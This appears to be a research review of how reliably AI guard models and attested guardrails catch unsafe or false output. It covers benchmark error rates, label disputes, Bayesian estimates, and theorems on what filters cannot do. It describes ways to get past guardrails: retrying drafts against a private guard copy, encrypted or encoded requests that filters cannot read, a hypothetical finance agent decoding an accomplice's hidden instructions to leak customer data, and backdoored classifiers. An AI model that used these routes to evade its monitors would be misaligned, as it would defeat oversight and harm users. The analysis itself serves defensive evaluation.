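Wu and colleagues also checked whether guards that explain their verdicts point to the right passage. The best model's explanations scored below 15% on word-level F1 when compared with the annotators' evidence. A guard's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the guard found the actual problem.

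TRACE has weaknesses of its own. Three AI models voted on the labels, and human annotators stepped in only when no model in the majority had quoted a passage that appeared in the text. The safe prompts came from real conversations and the unsafe ones from S-Eval, a collection built for safety testing, so a guard might tell them apart partly by style.

YuFeng-XGuard may also have had an advantage, because its makers at Alibaba used S-Eval as a key part of its training data and adopted S-Eval's list of harms as its default policy (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). Familiarity with S-Eval can't fully explain its scores, though, because Octopus, another Alibaba model trained on S-Eval, scored lower at all three stages.

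### The newest guard models

Most figures for the guard models of 2026 come from the people who built them.

| Guard model | Who measured | Test items | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Wu and colleagues | Answers | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 0.8B | Its makers | Prompts from seven benchmarks | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| COGNIT-Guard | Its makers | 607 items of the kind it was trained for | 1.6% | 0.4% |

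*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) comes from the company Astroware AI. A larger, four-billion-parameter version lowers the false alarm rate to 3.5%. Astroware reviewed the models' remaining failures and judged that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmarks had wrongly labeled harmful. If so, the true miss rate is well below 9.5%. But the company may have judged its own misses leniently, and someone with no stake in the model would have to repeat the review to settle it. This release checks only prompts, so it couldn't screen the finance agent's answers.

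The very low error rates in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) come from a small test. The model raised one false alarm on 238 safe items, so a second would have doubled the false-alarm rate, and it missed 6 of 369 violations. These results show that a guard can do very well on a narrow task its makers prepared it for, but not how it would do on anything else.

Larger tests find higher error rates. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own guard models with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. Its four-billion-parameter model flagged 9.8% of harmless content. The rates for gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models ranged from 17.8% to 29.2%, well above the 8.8% of benign prompts that a larger Qwen3Guard model misclassified in Young's test.

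*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new defence with established ones. Llama Guard 4 detected 69 to 73% of jailbreak attempts when it could check both the prompt and the answer, OpenAI's moderation service detected 33 to 40%, and the new defence detected 93 to 94%. Its developers had a reason to want the other systems to look weak, but Wu and colleagues, who were not promoting a rival guard, also found that Llama Guard 4 missed unsafe content much more often than it blocked safe content.

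### Why the same model gets different scores

The results for Llama Guard 3 8B show how much the test matters.

| Test | Unsafe items missed | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Curated violations, *What Can Be Enforced?* | 15% | 9% |
| Attacks on agents, *What Can Be Enforced?* | 46% | 10% |
| Prompts, Wu and colleagues | 27–42% (from F1) | Lower than the miss rate |
| Answers, Wu and colleagues | 34–51% (from F1) | Lower than the miss rate |
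| Prompts, Young | 78% | 3% |

Part of the spread comes from different definitions of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests the same model, with the same settings, on different kinds of violation. The miss rate triples on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Llama Guard's list of harms describes dangerous content, and an instruction can misdirect an agent without containing any. The AgentDojo test includes only 35 planted instructions, so the 46% figure is imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

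Young's 78% is far from the other results. Jailbreaks are harder to catch than plain harmful requests, and they make up most of Young's harmful prompts. The set-up may also have contributed, because Young wrote instructions for each model and used a program to interpret the replies. In a follow-up with five of the models, changing the instruction template shifted ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy by 20.7 points and Qwen3Guard's by 1.0. Young also found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were more accurate than the larger ones, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse. A single study's ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a guard model.

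A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on its threshold. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. A strict reading counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose reading counts them as safe. In tests by *YuFeng-XGuard*'s makers, switching from loose to strict raised the eight-billion-parameter model's F1 from 48.9% to 84.8% on prompts from a multilingual toxicity benchmark. On ToxicChat, the set of chatbot messages that Jin and colleagues used, the same switch lowered F1 from 81.3% to 63.7%. *Exstill* uses whichever reading scores better on each benchmark, as Qwen3Guard's makers do, but the operator of a deployed guardrail has to choose one reading in advance. An attested guardrail's threshold and instructions are part of the published wrapper, so a user can check whether they match the settings in a published test.

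Safety classifiers can perform better or worse in languages other than English. Of the 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested, 17 had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. HaloGuard's developers found in early tests that it missed more harmful prompts when they were translated. An early version of their training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and the resulting model rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe.

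### Test data that resemble the training data

A classifier usually does best on items that resemble its training examples, even items it has never seen. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard model separately on three datasets. On ToxicChat, the version trained on that dataset had an F1 of 83.7%, while the other two had 69.3% and 70.4%. The group's earlier model, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), showed a similar gap, with 82.3% against 68.0% and 71.8%. In these experiments, the versions trained on similar data thus scored 10 to 15 points higher. Young found a much larger gap for Qwen3Guard, but in accuracy rather than F1.

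A good score on familiar data can also hide specific faults. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes small classifiers that often flagged harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, a fault that didn't show up in their accuracy on familiar data. A change in typography that didn't alter the meaning lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

Contamination, where a benchmark's test questions end up in a classifier's training data, is a more extreme problem. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, compared public benchmarks with the classifier's training data and found 899 of the 900 rows of one benchmark there. The developers had included them unknowingly, and they excluded that benchmark from their results. Their check looked for text that was identical apart from capitals and spacing, so it would not have found paraphrases.

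*GuardNet* (2026) offers more indirect evidence. A public classifier had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen. The researchers conclude that it had memorised its training data. The zero might also mean that the second test contained a kind of harm the classifier was never meant to detect.

Making the kind of comparison that Baszta's makers did requires access to the training data. Wu and colleagues list the training data of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 as in-house, so outsiders can't check whether Qwen3Guard's 91.0% on Young's public prompts reflects memorisation. Outsiders can write new test prompts and keep them private, but each set loses its value once developers train on it.

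### Disagreement over labels

Every measured error rate depends on the labels being right. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares AI models as annotators on BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and reports that any two disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples. If one of those annotators served as the guardrail and another supplied the labels, the guardrail would appear to err on 10 to 20% of items. The best miss rates from independent tests are about the same.

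Human labels vary too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, another common dataset, 27.5% of the labels switched between safe and harmful. When the new annotators disagreed with each other, they mostly differed by one step on a four-point scale, which suggests that many of the changes involved borderline prompts. Training on the new labels raised average F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811.

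Some disagreements come from the categories. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 cases in which most human raters disagreed with most AI raters. Some of the human raters had put a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, when it also belonged under another, such as non-violent crime. Datasets also define their categories differently. When YuFeng-XGuard's developers relabelled data from many sources under one policy, some items changed between safe and unsafe, and they removed some of these, about 10% of the data.

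Differences of two or three points between guard models therefore mean very little. Label disputes are a weaker explanation when a guard misses a third or more of harmful answers, as Llama Guard 3 8B does in TRACE, unless the benchmark and the guard define harm very differently.

### Average errors and chosen inputs

A benchmark estimates how often a guard errs on items like those in the sample, which is useful to an honest developer whose traffic resembles the test data. It can rule out a very weak guard and show whether a guard more often approves unsafe items or blocks safe ones. To calculate the chance that a particular approved answer is safe, a user would need both these error rates and the base rate of unsafe answers.

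Suppose a dishonest developer writes misleading answers that are as hard to detect as the unsafe answers in TRACE and tests them on a private copy of YuFeng-XGuard. With a miss rate of 10.6%, about one draft in nine would pass, and the developer could send users only that draft, with a valid proof. The benchmark's miss rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on this developer's success rate than to an estimate of it.

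Average scores also combine results for easy and hard attacks. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranged from 49% for some types of jailbreak to 100% for another, and an attacker who knows these rates can choose the type that works best. In TRACE, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 score on answers is 86% overall but 35% for one of the ten attack types.

Even those figures come from attacks that nobody had tailored to the guard. Some attacks in Chang and colleagues' test did adjust to feedback, but they targeted the chatbots behind the guard. To measure how often a classifier errs on inputs chosen to defeat it, testers have to attack that classifier and keep adjusting their inputs based on its verdicts, rather than use a fixed list of test items.

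## What a passed check says about an output, in numbers

A user who has verified the finance agent's proof knows that the guardrail checked this answer and let it through. The chance that the answer is still unsafe depends on the guardrail's two error rates and on the share of the agent's answers that were unsafe before the check. Jin and colleagues measured the error rates of both their guardrails, using examples from the same two datasets as their speed tests.

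| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki fact-checker | Not factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki fact-checker | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe items and flagged 11% of the safe ones. Loki missed 19% of the false answers and blocked 39% of the true ones.

Loki's figures come from a very small test. *FacTool* (2023) introduced the dataset, which contains 50 answers, 23 factual and 27 non-factual. An answer is labeled non-factual if any of its claims is. Catching 22 of the 27 non-factual answers and passing 14 of the 23 factual ones would give exactly the four figures in the table, so Jin and colleagues very probably scored whole answers rather than single claims. With 5 misses in 27, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 6% to 38%.

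### From error rates to a probability

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all items checked that are in fact unsafe. Let *m* be the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item is unsafe, given that it passed, is

P(unsafe | passed) = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

The probability that a passed item is unsafe is the share of all items that are unsafe and pass, divided by the share that pass. At a base rate of 1%, 100 of every 10,000 items are unsafe. Llama Guard passes 46 of those 100 and 8,811 of the 9,900 safe items, so 46 of the 8,857 items that pass are unsafe, or about 0.5%.

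| Base rate | Unsafe, given a pass from Llama Guard | False, given a pass from Loki |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 7% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 23% | 13% | 8% |
| 50% | 34% | 23% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 23% row uses the share of unsafe items in Jin and colleagues' test of Llama Guard. Precision depends on this share, and their precision and recall figures are consistent only if it was about 23%. The rate in ordinary use may be about a third of that. In *ToxicChat* (2023), annotators labelled 7.22% of a random sample of real chatbot messages toxic.

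Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by *m*/(1 − *f*), which is 0.52 for Llama Guard and 0.30 for Loki. A pass from Llama Guard therefore roughly halves the odds, whatever they were before. The answer in the first row is very probably safe mainly because 99% of the answers checked were safe.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related correction to published test scores by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Even rough estimates of prevalence changed which harms looked most pressing. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to publish its two error rates with an estimate of the base rate in the traffic it screens.

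### Who sets the base rate

A dishonest developer who submits only misleading answers sets *b* to 100%. The miss rate then cancels out of the formula, and every answer that passes is unsafe. A better classifier would let fewer of them through, but the last row of the table would stay the same unless it caught all of them. The attestation gives the user no way to estimate *b*.

The miss rate also varies with the test set, the wording and the language. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Llama Guard 3's miss rate tripled from one test set to another, and a small language model used as a judge missed 3.7% of violations in their original form but 88.9% after they were rewritten to look safe. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation in many languages, found that Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of prompts in Igbo, compared with 30 to 50% or more in many other languages. The study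 counts all these prompts as unsafe, which is a strict standard, but it applies that standard equally to every language.

An error rate depends on both the classifier and the inputs it is tested on. The 46% in Jin and colleagues' table is Llama Guard's error rate on their sample from ToxicChat. It is at best a starting point for estimating the error rate with an agent whose developer picks the topics, wording and language.

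### Several drafts, one proof

The developer can also try more than once. If each draft passes with probability *m*, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of *k* drafts passes is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

At Llama Guard's miss rate of 46%, the probability that at least one draft passes is 84% for 3 drafts and 95% for 5.

| Miss rate | At least one of 3 passes | At least one of 5 passes | Drafts needed for 95% |
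|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (Llama Guard 3) | 84% | 95% | 5 |
| 18.5% (Loki) | 46% | 64% | 15 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 299 |

Even the guard in the last row would be a small obstacle. Llama Guard takes 0.42 seconds per check on an ordinary server, and at that speed, a guard that missed only 1% would check 299 drafts in about two minutes.

Real drafts are not independent, though. A classifier that always gives the same text the same label will reject the same draft every time, and rewordings of one message have a lot in common. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect on averages, using records of repeated attempts to jailbreak chatbots with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that all attempts would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The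 average over all the requests fell more slowly, because some requests had only a tiny chance of success at each attempt.

Suppose half of a developer's misleading messages pass the check 82% of the time and the other half pass 10% of the time, for an average of 46%. The chance that at least one of three drafts of a message passes is then 63% on average, compared with 84% if every message passed 46% of the time. With five drafts, the chance is 70%, compared with 95%.

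This should not reassure the user much, because the developer can drop the messages that are hard to get past the check and keep the easy ones. A developer who revises each draft based on the last verdict may also do better than one who makes independent tries. The figures in the table are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a determined developer can achieve.

None of this appears in the proof, because the signed hash doesn't cover rejected drafts. The wrapper could count the drafts it rejects and include that number in the signed data, but the count would leave out any drafts the developer had tested on a private copy.

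### Two checks instead of one

A natural response is to add a second guardrail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument for layers of protection. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. The paper then examines whether AI safety techniques fail independently.

For two checks that see the same input and have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate exactly:

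*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. With two checks that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + *ρ* × 9%. The pair misses 1% if the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 10% if both checks miss exactly the same items (*ρ* = 1), in which case the second check adds nothing. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the limits for any pair. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, and it can fall to zero if each check catches everything the other misses. There is seldom a reason to expect zero, because an item that is hard for one check tends to be hard for others.

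Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two language models as judges on 560 agent actions that a guardrail ought to block. Each judge missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Adding the second judge therefore only halved the misses. Using judges from different companies helped little.

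Combining a judge with a set of 174 written rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and together with one of those judges they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. Yang does not conclude that rules and judges err independently, because the data were too sparse to establish it. The rules missed 53% on a collection of cloud computing cases they had not been written for.

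So a second guardrail should work differently from the first, and its own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added another pack of rules, the rules' miss rate when used alone fell by a fifth, but every three-judge stack Yang tried them with let through the same actions as before. The new rules caught only what the judges already caught or, in one case, what the rest of the stack would have stopped anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors tend to coincide, which is a reason not to expect better models to solve this.

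Requiring an item to pass two guards also blocks more safe items, because a false alarm from either guard is enough to block it. The less the guards' errors overlap, the fewer unsafe items they miss, but the more safe items they block. Two guards with Llama Guard's 11% false alarm rate would together block 21% of safe items if their false alarms were independent.

Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from one. Even at a joint miss rate of 1.3%, a developer with about 240 independent drafts has a 95% chance of getting at least one past both checks, according to the retry formula.

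### How many clean tests would be enough

If a guardrail catches all *n* harmful items in a test, its miss rate may still be above zero, because a guardrail with a small miss rate *p* would catch all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

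Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. For a guardrail, no misses in 3,000 harmful tests puts the miss rate below about 0.1%. One miss would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, can show only that a failure rate is below 0.57%, even when no prompt causes a failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes almost 30,000 tests without a failure.

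Those counts assume that the tests are independent, but test prompts often come in families written from one template. Kaur corrects for this approximately by dividing *n* by 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, where *c* is the size of a family and *r* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as a single trial.

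More basically, the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. A guard that catches everything in the test set could still miss everything in a region the test set barely covers, and no value of *n* would reveal this. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

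If the miss rate is 0.1%, the tester has a 95% chance of finding at least one miss in about 3,000 independent tests. The dishonest developer has the same chance with about 3,000 independent drafts, which take 21 minutes to check at Llama Guard's speed. The developer needs only one miss, while the tester needs all 3,000 results to be clean and representative.

### What an honest developer's proof is worth

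An honest developer sends the agent's answer if it passes the check, and doesn't search for drafts that will pass. The base rate is then the agent's ordinary rate of bad answers, and a miss rate measured on similar material is a fair estimate of the check's miss rate on these answers. The Bayes table therefore applies unchanged, and the proof has a definite value.

Suppose that half the developers who advertise a guardrail don't run it, and that 7.22% of answers are unsafe, as in ToxicChat. Without proof that the guardrail ran, 5.7% of the answers that reach users are unsafe, because only some of them have passed Llama Guard. With proof, the figure is 3.9%. Proof makes a bigger difference when the guardrail is better. With the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured for YuFeng-XGuard on answers, it would lower the figure from 4.4% to 1.0%.

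These gains shrink quickly once some of the developers with proofs are dishonest. Suppose 100 developers each send 100 answers through Llama Guard. Ninety-five are honest, and 1% of their answers are unsafe. The other five submit only unsafe answers that have already passed a private copy of the guardrail, so all 500 pass. Before the check, 595 of the 10,000 answers are unsafe, or 5.95%. Afterwards, about 544 of the 8,914 that pass are unsafe, or 6.1%. The share rises slightly because the guardrail blocks 51 unsafe answers and more than a thousand safe ones from the honest developers, but none from the dishonest five. An honest developer's proof is therefore most useful to users who have some other reason to believe that the developer is honest.

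## Mathematical proofs of what filters cannot do

The calculations so far take the miss rate as given. Several theorems show, each under its own assumptions, that no classifier can reduce it to zero. Those assumptions determine whether a theorem applies to the finance agent. Researchers in this field call a guardrail that accepts or rejects text a filter.

### Harmful prompts that look innocent

Guard models are usually much smaller than the chatbots they protect, because checking every message with a large model would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no prompt filter much faster than the model it protects can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones for some models (Theorem 1).

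A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker chooses two large primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*, a number *r* and a step count *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder left after squaring *r* *t* times and dividing by *n*. A solver has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers hardly help. The maker, who knows *p* and *q*, can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

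If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With very large primes, the solver would have to factor *n* to find this shortcut. Nobody has proved that there is no other fast method, but cryptographers have worked with that assumption for decades.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses the solution to a puzzle as an encryption key. A sender encrypts a harmful request with this key, then combines the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. Language models use random bits to choose among likely next words, so a model that writes innocent prompts can use this string instead and produce a prompt that reads like any other. Ball and colleagues construct a target model that recovers the bits, solves the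 puzzle and obeys the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably tell these prompts from innocent ones, so if it passes innocent prompts, it passes nearly all of these too.

The theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, where *t* is the number of steps the model can spend on the puzzle and *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half and the model could spend a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million. It does not cover filters whose computing power is a constant fraction of the model's, such as a tenth. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, concludes that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's own, which is more than this proof establishes.

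The target model is also contrived, as its designers admit. They reply that an outside party's filter should work with any model, so one model on which it fails is enough to refute a general guarantee. They add that weaknesses that looked artificial have proved real before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed a theoretical edge case. In the small experiments they added for the conference, 34% of known jailbreak prompts got past one public guard model and 79% got past another, and disguising the prompts mostly raised those shares. The undisguised prompts contained no puzzle, so the failures on them are ordinary classifier errors and not evidence for the theorem.

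### An agent with an accomplice

Two more theorems by Ball and colleagues drop the limit on the filter's speed but require the model to cooperate with the sender. They hold against any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. One of them assumes a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

| Theorem | What the filter checks | Filters that fail | Assumption | What the proof sets up |
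|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A model that solves hidden puzzles |
| 2 | Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions | A secret key that sender and model share |
| 3 | Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption | A public key that belongs to the model |
| 4 | Prompts and answers | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A special measure of harm |

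A private agent could fit Theorems 2 and 3 quite well. Suppose the finance agent's developer gives it a secret key, and an accomplice sends it encrypted instructions disguised as ordinary questions about shares. The guardrail checks each message and finds nothing wrong, and the TEE signs a valid proof. The accomplice might then get the agent to hand over other customers' data. This is harder if the developer can add only text after the measurement, as Jin and colleagues recommend, because the language model itself or software that users can inspect would have to do the decryption.

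Answers can carry hidden content as well. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that can apply any encoding its user describes, and a user who may know an encoding that the guardrail doesn't. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a harmful one in encoded form. A guardrail that must treat encoded harmful answers as harmful therefore has to block everything or permit everything. Glukhov and colleagues note that existing models may not follow encoding instructions reliably, though a model with access to a code interpreter comes closer.

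Encryption doesn't help a developer who wants to mislead an ordinary customer, because false advice works only if the customer can read it, and then the guardrail can read it too. The guardrail then has to judge whether the advice is harmful.

### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

That kind of judgment motivates Theorem 4. For any model *M* whose answers are varied enough, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from *M*'s. They suggest thinking of the measure as the world itself, which reveals the damage later. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

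The proof, however, uses a different kind of harm. The second model hides a message inside a puzzle in the wording of its answer, and the measure of harm is computed by solving the puzzle and scoring the answer by that message. In the main version, the puzzle takes too long for any filter or reader to solve, although the construction also allows easier puzzles. This proves that harm can be infeasible to detect under some definitions of harm, but not that the harm in the business plan, or in a false claim about a company's profits, is of this kind.

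Ball and colleagues also say that ultimately the only way to judge an answer's harm is to act on it. That is too strong as a general rule. In Jin and colleagues' test, Loki caught about four in five of the non-factual answers by searching the web, without anyone having to act on them. The claim is more plausible for advice whose effect depends on next year's prices or on a reader's debts, but the theorem isn't needed to see that such advice is hard to judge.

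Some guardrails rewrite text instead of blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts cannot at once respond smoothly to small changes in wording, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every unsafe prompt safe. The result does not cover systems whose classifiers can reject a prompt, such as an agent with a blocking guardrail.

### What Vassilev's theorem proves

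In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, derives this result from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a set of rules is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, it leaves some true statements unprovable.

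Vassilev uses a 1974 version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, Vassilev considers this statement:

*Every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n.*

The proof then has four steps:

1. Only finitely many programs have a length of *n* bits or less, and each prints at most one string. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
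2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that tries all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
3. This search program has a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million and the fixed part has 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
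4. A program much shorter than *n* has therefore printed the prompt, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can never verify it for any prompt, although it is often true.

The argument shows that a checker can't prove how far certain prompts can be compressed, but it doesn't follow that every policy can be evaded by some adversarial prompt. A guardrail can block a prompt without such a proof. Vassilev even defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, so every *x* in the proof is a prompt that the policy has already blocked. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that refuses every message, which no prompt can evade.

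A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one case of the proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt. The statement is then false for all of these prompts, and the theorem holds simply because a sound checker cannot prove a false statement.

For a trained guardrail, that may be the only branch left. The search program has to contain the guardrail, and a guard model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens takes about four megabytes. The contradiction in step 4 requires *n* to be larger than the search program. But a program that quotes the prompt is far shorter than the search program, so the statement is false for every prompt that fits in the context window.

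Every useful guardrail for ordinary language may well have a hole, but the long record of jailbreaks is better evidence of that than this theorem.

### Whether failures exist and how often they occur

A guardrail that blocks everything misses nothing, so a meaningful impossibility theorem must also require guardrails to pass permitted outputs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guardrail exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any string, an exact guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program always stops and correctly classifies any output as forbidden or permitted.

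An exact guardrail is a program that decides the policy correctly in every case. If the policy is undecidable, no such program exists, so every guardrail makes errors. It must make infinitely many, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a list and obtain an exact guardrail.

A filter can check any text for certain banned phrases, but by Gödel's theorem no filter can block exactly the false sentences of arithmetic. Nor can a filter block exactly the programs that would ever take a harmful action, because a program may do nothing for a very long time and then act, and no general method can predict whether it will act.

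The finance agent's fact-checker does not face the same obstacle, because the agent's answers have a maximum length. There are therefore only finitely many forbidden answers, and a complete list of them would be an exact guardrail. That list exists mathematically, though nobody could write it out. Amer and colleagues also prove a result about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion", so it does not describe a customer reading investment advice.

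Amer and colleagues show that a guardrail can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in practice. Whatever the probabilities of a model's outputs, some finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of the total. A guardrail that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never misses a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. No single method can build such guardrails in every case for an undecidable policy, but their existence shows that an impossibility theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. Such a theorem is compatible with any miss rate above zero, so the actual rate still has to be measured.

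An average doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who looks for the errors, however. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use:

*α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the share of uses that come from an attacker, *σ* is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guardrail, and *λ* is the least damage such an output does. If *α* is 5%, *σ* is 10% and *λ* is $1,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. If the agent's developer is the attacker, *α* is 100% and this minimum rises to $100. None of these numbers comes from a theorem. Testers can estimate *σ* by attacking the guardrail, and *α* depends on who develops agents and why.

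### Permitted answers that combine into a forbidden one

All these theorems treat harm as a property of one prompt or one answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a person can obtain several permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. A guardrail that sees one answer at a time cannot recognise the combination, even if it judges each answer perfectly.

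The same problem can arise without any effort by the user. Suppose the finance agent makes ten suggestions over time, each to put a tenth of a customer's savings into a different fund, and all ten funds hold the same crypto token. Each suggestion may be true and moderate, and could carry a valid proof. Together they amount to advice to put all the savings into one token, which the agent in Jin and colleagues' demonstration rightly refused to give.

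A guardrail that keeps the customer's history could catch this, but not if the suggestions came from several agents or accounts. Glukhov and colleagues also qualify their claim by noting that whoever assembles the pieces has to know how they fit together, which makes very small pieces useless. For example, any guardrail permits the letters of the alphabet, but a person who can arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text.

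A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), measures how much forbidden knowledge a person can infer from a model's answers, instead of checking whether each answer is allowed. It proves that any defence that limits this leakage also makes the model less useful. Developers have to weigh that loss of usefulness, but it isn't a reason to give up on the defence.

### Who trained the guardrail

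A published hash fixes a guard model's weights but does not show who trained it or with what intentions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted trainer can give a classifier a backdoor, which lets the holder of a secret key get the verdict they want on any input by altering it slightly. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

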